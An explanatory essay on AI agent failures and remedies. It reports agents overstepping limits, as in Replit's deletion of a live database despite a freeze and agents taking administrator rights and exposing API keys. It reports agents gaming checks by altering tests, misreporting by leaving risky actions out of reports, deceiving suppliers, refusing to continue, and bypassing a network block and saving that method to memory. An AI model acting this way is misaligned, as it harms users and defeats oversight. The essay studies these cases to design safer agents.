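*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered products from suppliers by email and instructed a second agent to stock the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

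The breakdowns usually began in the same way:

1. The agent placed an order and received an email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day.
3. It told the second agent to stock the machine, which returned an error because the goods were not in storage.
4. It treated the error as a serious fault and tried to resolve it, when it only had to wait or check the inventory again later.

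In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent also misread the rules and assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It then refused to continue. It counted a loss of $24 and a remaining balance of $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days (calculated).

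Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. An agent using o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but after hundreds of messages without progress, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread a delivery email, noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine, and went back to selling.

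Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and report that every model had runs that went off course, but they don't count the breakdowns. Their financial results are only a rough substitute for a count, because an agent can lose money without escalating anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and o3-mini in four. Four of the five runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days without a sale.

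A full memory does not seem to explain the failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory did. The misread delivery date is a better explanation for many of the runs, and it suggests that an agent should check the fact a crisis depends on before responding to it.

### What newer models do on the benchmark

Newer models have since replaced those. Andon Labs' revised benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent a full year and scores it on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the earlier decline. The new version includes delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers, but it also provides better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models.

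The company does not publish a breakdown rate for the new version either. Even if six runs had no breakdowns, the true rate could be as high as 46 per cent (calculated, at 95 per cent confidence). But the leading models' high averages make frequent early collapses unlikely.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. The agents kept the business running, but in ways an owner might well have forbidden.

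### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He had been building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported failures, records that the agent ran destructive commands on the live system anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project.

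When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, it explained the deletion by saying it had panicked after database queries came back empty (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized*). SFist (2025) reports that the screenshots also contain the phrase "catastrophic failure of judgment".

Empty query results may have triggered the deletion, but the agent's answer is weak evidence for this. A language model writes such an answer from the text of the conversation and has no reliable record of the computation that produced the earlier command. Lemkin's question had already described the act as a violation, which made a confession the natural reply. "Panicked" is also a common human explanation for a rash act, so a model could produce it whatever the cause. Stronger evidence would be a log of every command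 and result the agent received, together with repeated runs from the same starting state, with and without empty query results.

The agent also said the deletion could not be reversed, and this claim is easier to check. The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes, and a report reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that still existed.

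The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent was still able to delete the database. Nolan reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. This is a better remedy than a more emphatic instruction because it works regardless of what the agent concludes about the situation.

### Harmless errors and unsafe workarounds

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer existed or a refusal of access, without trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (65 per cent), the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

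In one run, a website refused an agent's request for a dataset because of too many requests. The agent searched the rest of the site, found the owner's résumé and used a simulated email tool to write to the owner uninvited. In another run, the agent lacked permission to read a file. It discovered that it could get administrator rights and used them to print every setting on the system, including the protected secret and the researchers' key to OpenAI's service.

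In a trial run, an agent's response to a harmless missing file caused an emergency outside the experiment. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file from that person's public code collections. One contained a well-known AI safety test with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

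A language model did most of the rating. Its ratings matched those of human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5 per cent of cases and on severity in 89.2 per cent. In 406 successful runs without errors, it found only one medium-risk behaviour and none of high risk. A second model agreed with the first in 82 per cent of cases on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour, which suggests that the headline figure depends somewhat on the rater.

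The mix of tests also affects the 65 per cent figure. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved a missing web page (calculated), so the figure is not an estimate of how often errors lead to trouble in everyday use. The categories are also broad enough to include false claims of success and unsafe advice as well as break-ins, so not all of the 1,297 runs are comparable to the Replit incident.

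The number of risky behaviours depended heavily on the type of error. The researchers counted 6 medium- or high-risk behaviours in 72 GPT-5 runs with a missing software package, and 151 in 72 runs in which the agent lacked permission to read a file (both totals calculated from the published counts). Someone may have denied access on purpose, but the agents often treated the denial as an obstacle to get round, like a missing package.

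Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not reduce the overall rate. Jha and colleagues treat the link with capability as tentative because they had fewer runs for the other models.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

If an agent has no acceptable way to end a blocked task, it is under pressure to do something it shouldn't. In Vending-Bench, the agent received an automatic message to continue whenever it stopped using its tools. In a small test by Jha and colleagues, Claude Code stopped at a network block, but a setting that made it keep working until it reached its goal restarted it. It then bypassed the block and saved the method in a memory that later agents would read.

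*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with a barrier that they could not legitimately remove. Some guessed administrator passwords or altered the tests so that unfinished work would pass. Agents made every unsafe request after gathering enough evidence that they were blocked. When it had no tool for handing the task to someone else, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18 per cent of such runs. With the tool, agents made unsafe requests in only 29 runs across all the models, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

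This is encouraging because the remedy is easy to apply. The agent only needs to report what blocked it and leave the rest undone. It does not need a mentor who answers within one step, which is an assumption in the theory of asking for help.

Agents find it harder to stop when the rules contain an exception for emergencies. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents office tasks that they can complete only by doing something forbidden, such as releasing an unapproved payment. The people who could approve it are away, so the agent has to stop just short of its goal. Many tasks also offer an emergency option whose conditions are not met, so an agent could give itself authority it lacks by describing an ordinary delay as an emergency. Designers can prevent this by having the tool check the conditions itself. For example, a payment system could release an emergency payment only if its own records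 show that a supplier will cut off electricity that day.

Boundary violations are common among reported failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* assigns 261 of its 695 cases to this category. These cases cannot show how often agents violate boundaries, because nobody reports the many tasks in which nothing went wrong.

### Undo as a safety mechanism

It helps to be able to reverse a response that may turn out to be wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to cloud services, the networks of computers behind websites and applications. The system divides the work among language-model agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. A fixed program determines which agent acts next.

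Its safety condition, Transactional No-Regression, treats each attempted repair like a database transaction, which either takes full effect or leaves no trace:

1. The system records how bad the failure is, for example from the alerts that are active.
2. The repair agent carries out a limited series of commands. It may use only commands that the system knows how to reverse, and no other agent may change the service at the same time.
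3. The system measures the failure again.
4. If the service is worse than before, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The repair agent can then try something else.

If μ(s) measures how bad state s is, the condition guarantees that μ(s_after) ≤ μ(s_before) once the attempt is over. The order in which the agent undoes its actions matters. Suppose the agent creates a new settings file and then points a payment service to it. If it deleted the file first when undoing these steps, the service would briefly depend on a file that no longer existed.

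The promise is useful, but it covers only the outcome of a failed attempt, which will not leave the service worse off. The repair may not work, and the service may get worse during the attempt, which customers may notice. The promise also depends on what μ measures. A repair that exposes every password can still satisfy it if μ counts failed requests but not leaked passwords.

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of staged cloud failures. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to undoing a failed repair and trying again. Many problems may still have gone unrepaired, since a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would be a 1.5-fold improvement. But the result does show that a safety rule can make an agent more useful, because the agent can risk trying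 a repair that might fail.

An agent also has to know what its last command did before it can reverse that command. *UndoBench* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without a fault. In its final test set, agents completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks without a fault. When a fault occurred in a task they could otherwise complete, they recovered only 46.7 per cent of the time.

One such fault is a lost confirmation. An agent orders a payment and the bank makes it, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it pays twice. In a scripted demonstration on two tasks, querying the current state prevented the second attempt in all 40 simulated cases. The same kind of query would have shown the Vending-Bench agents that their goods had not arrived yet.

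### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email or a secret. A company may be able to refund a payment, but the customer will still have spent hours without money. A deleted record may be recoverable from a backup, unless the agent deleted the backup too.

Even a successful rollback can lose data. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. In a live online shop, a similar rollback could erase orders customers had placed since the checkpoint, so the agent or its operator would have to save those orders separately first.

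An agent restricted to reversible actions will sometimes be unable to help. If attackers are copying customer records, the right response may be to disconnect a server at once, even though the lost sales cannot be recovered. Engineers can authorise this action in advance and require a person's approval for other irreversible actions.

They can also delay some irreversible actions to leave time to cancel them. If the mail system had held the agent's messages to strangers for an hour before sending them, the owner of the vending machine would have had time to cancel the report to the FBI.
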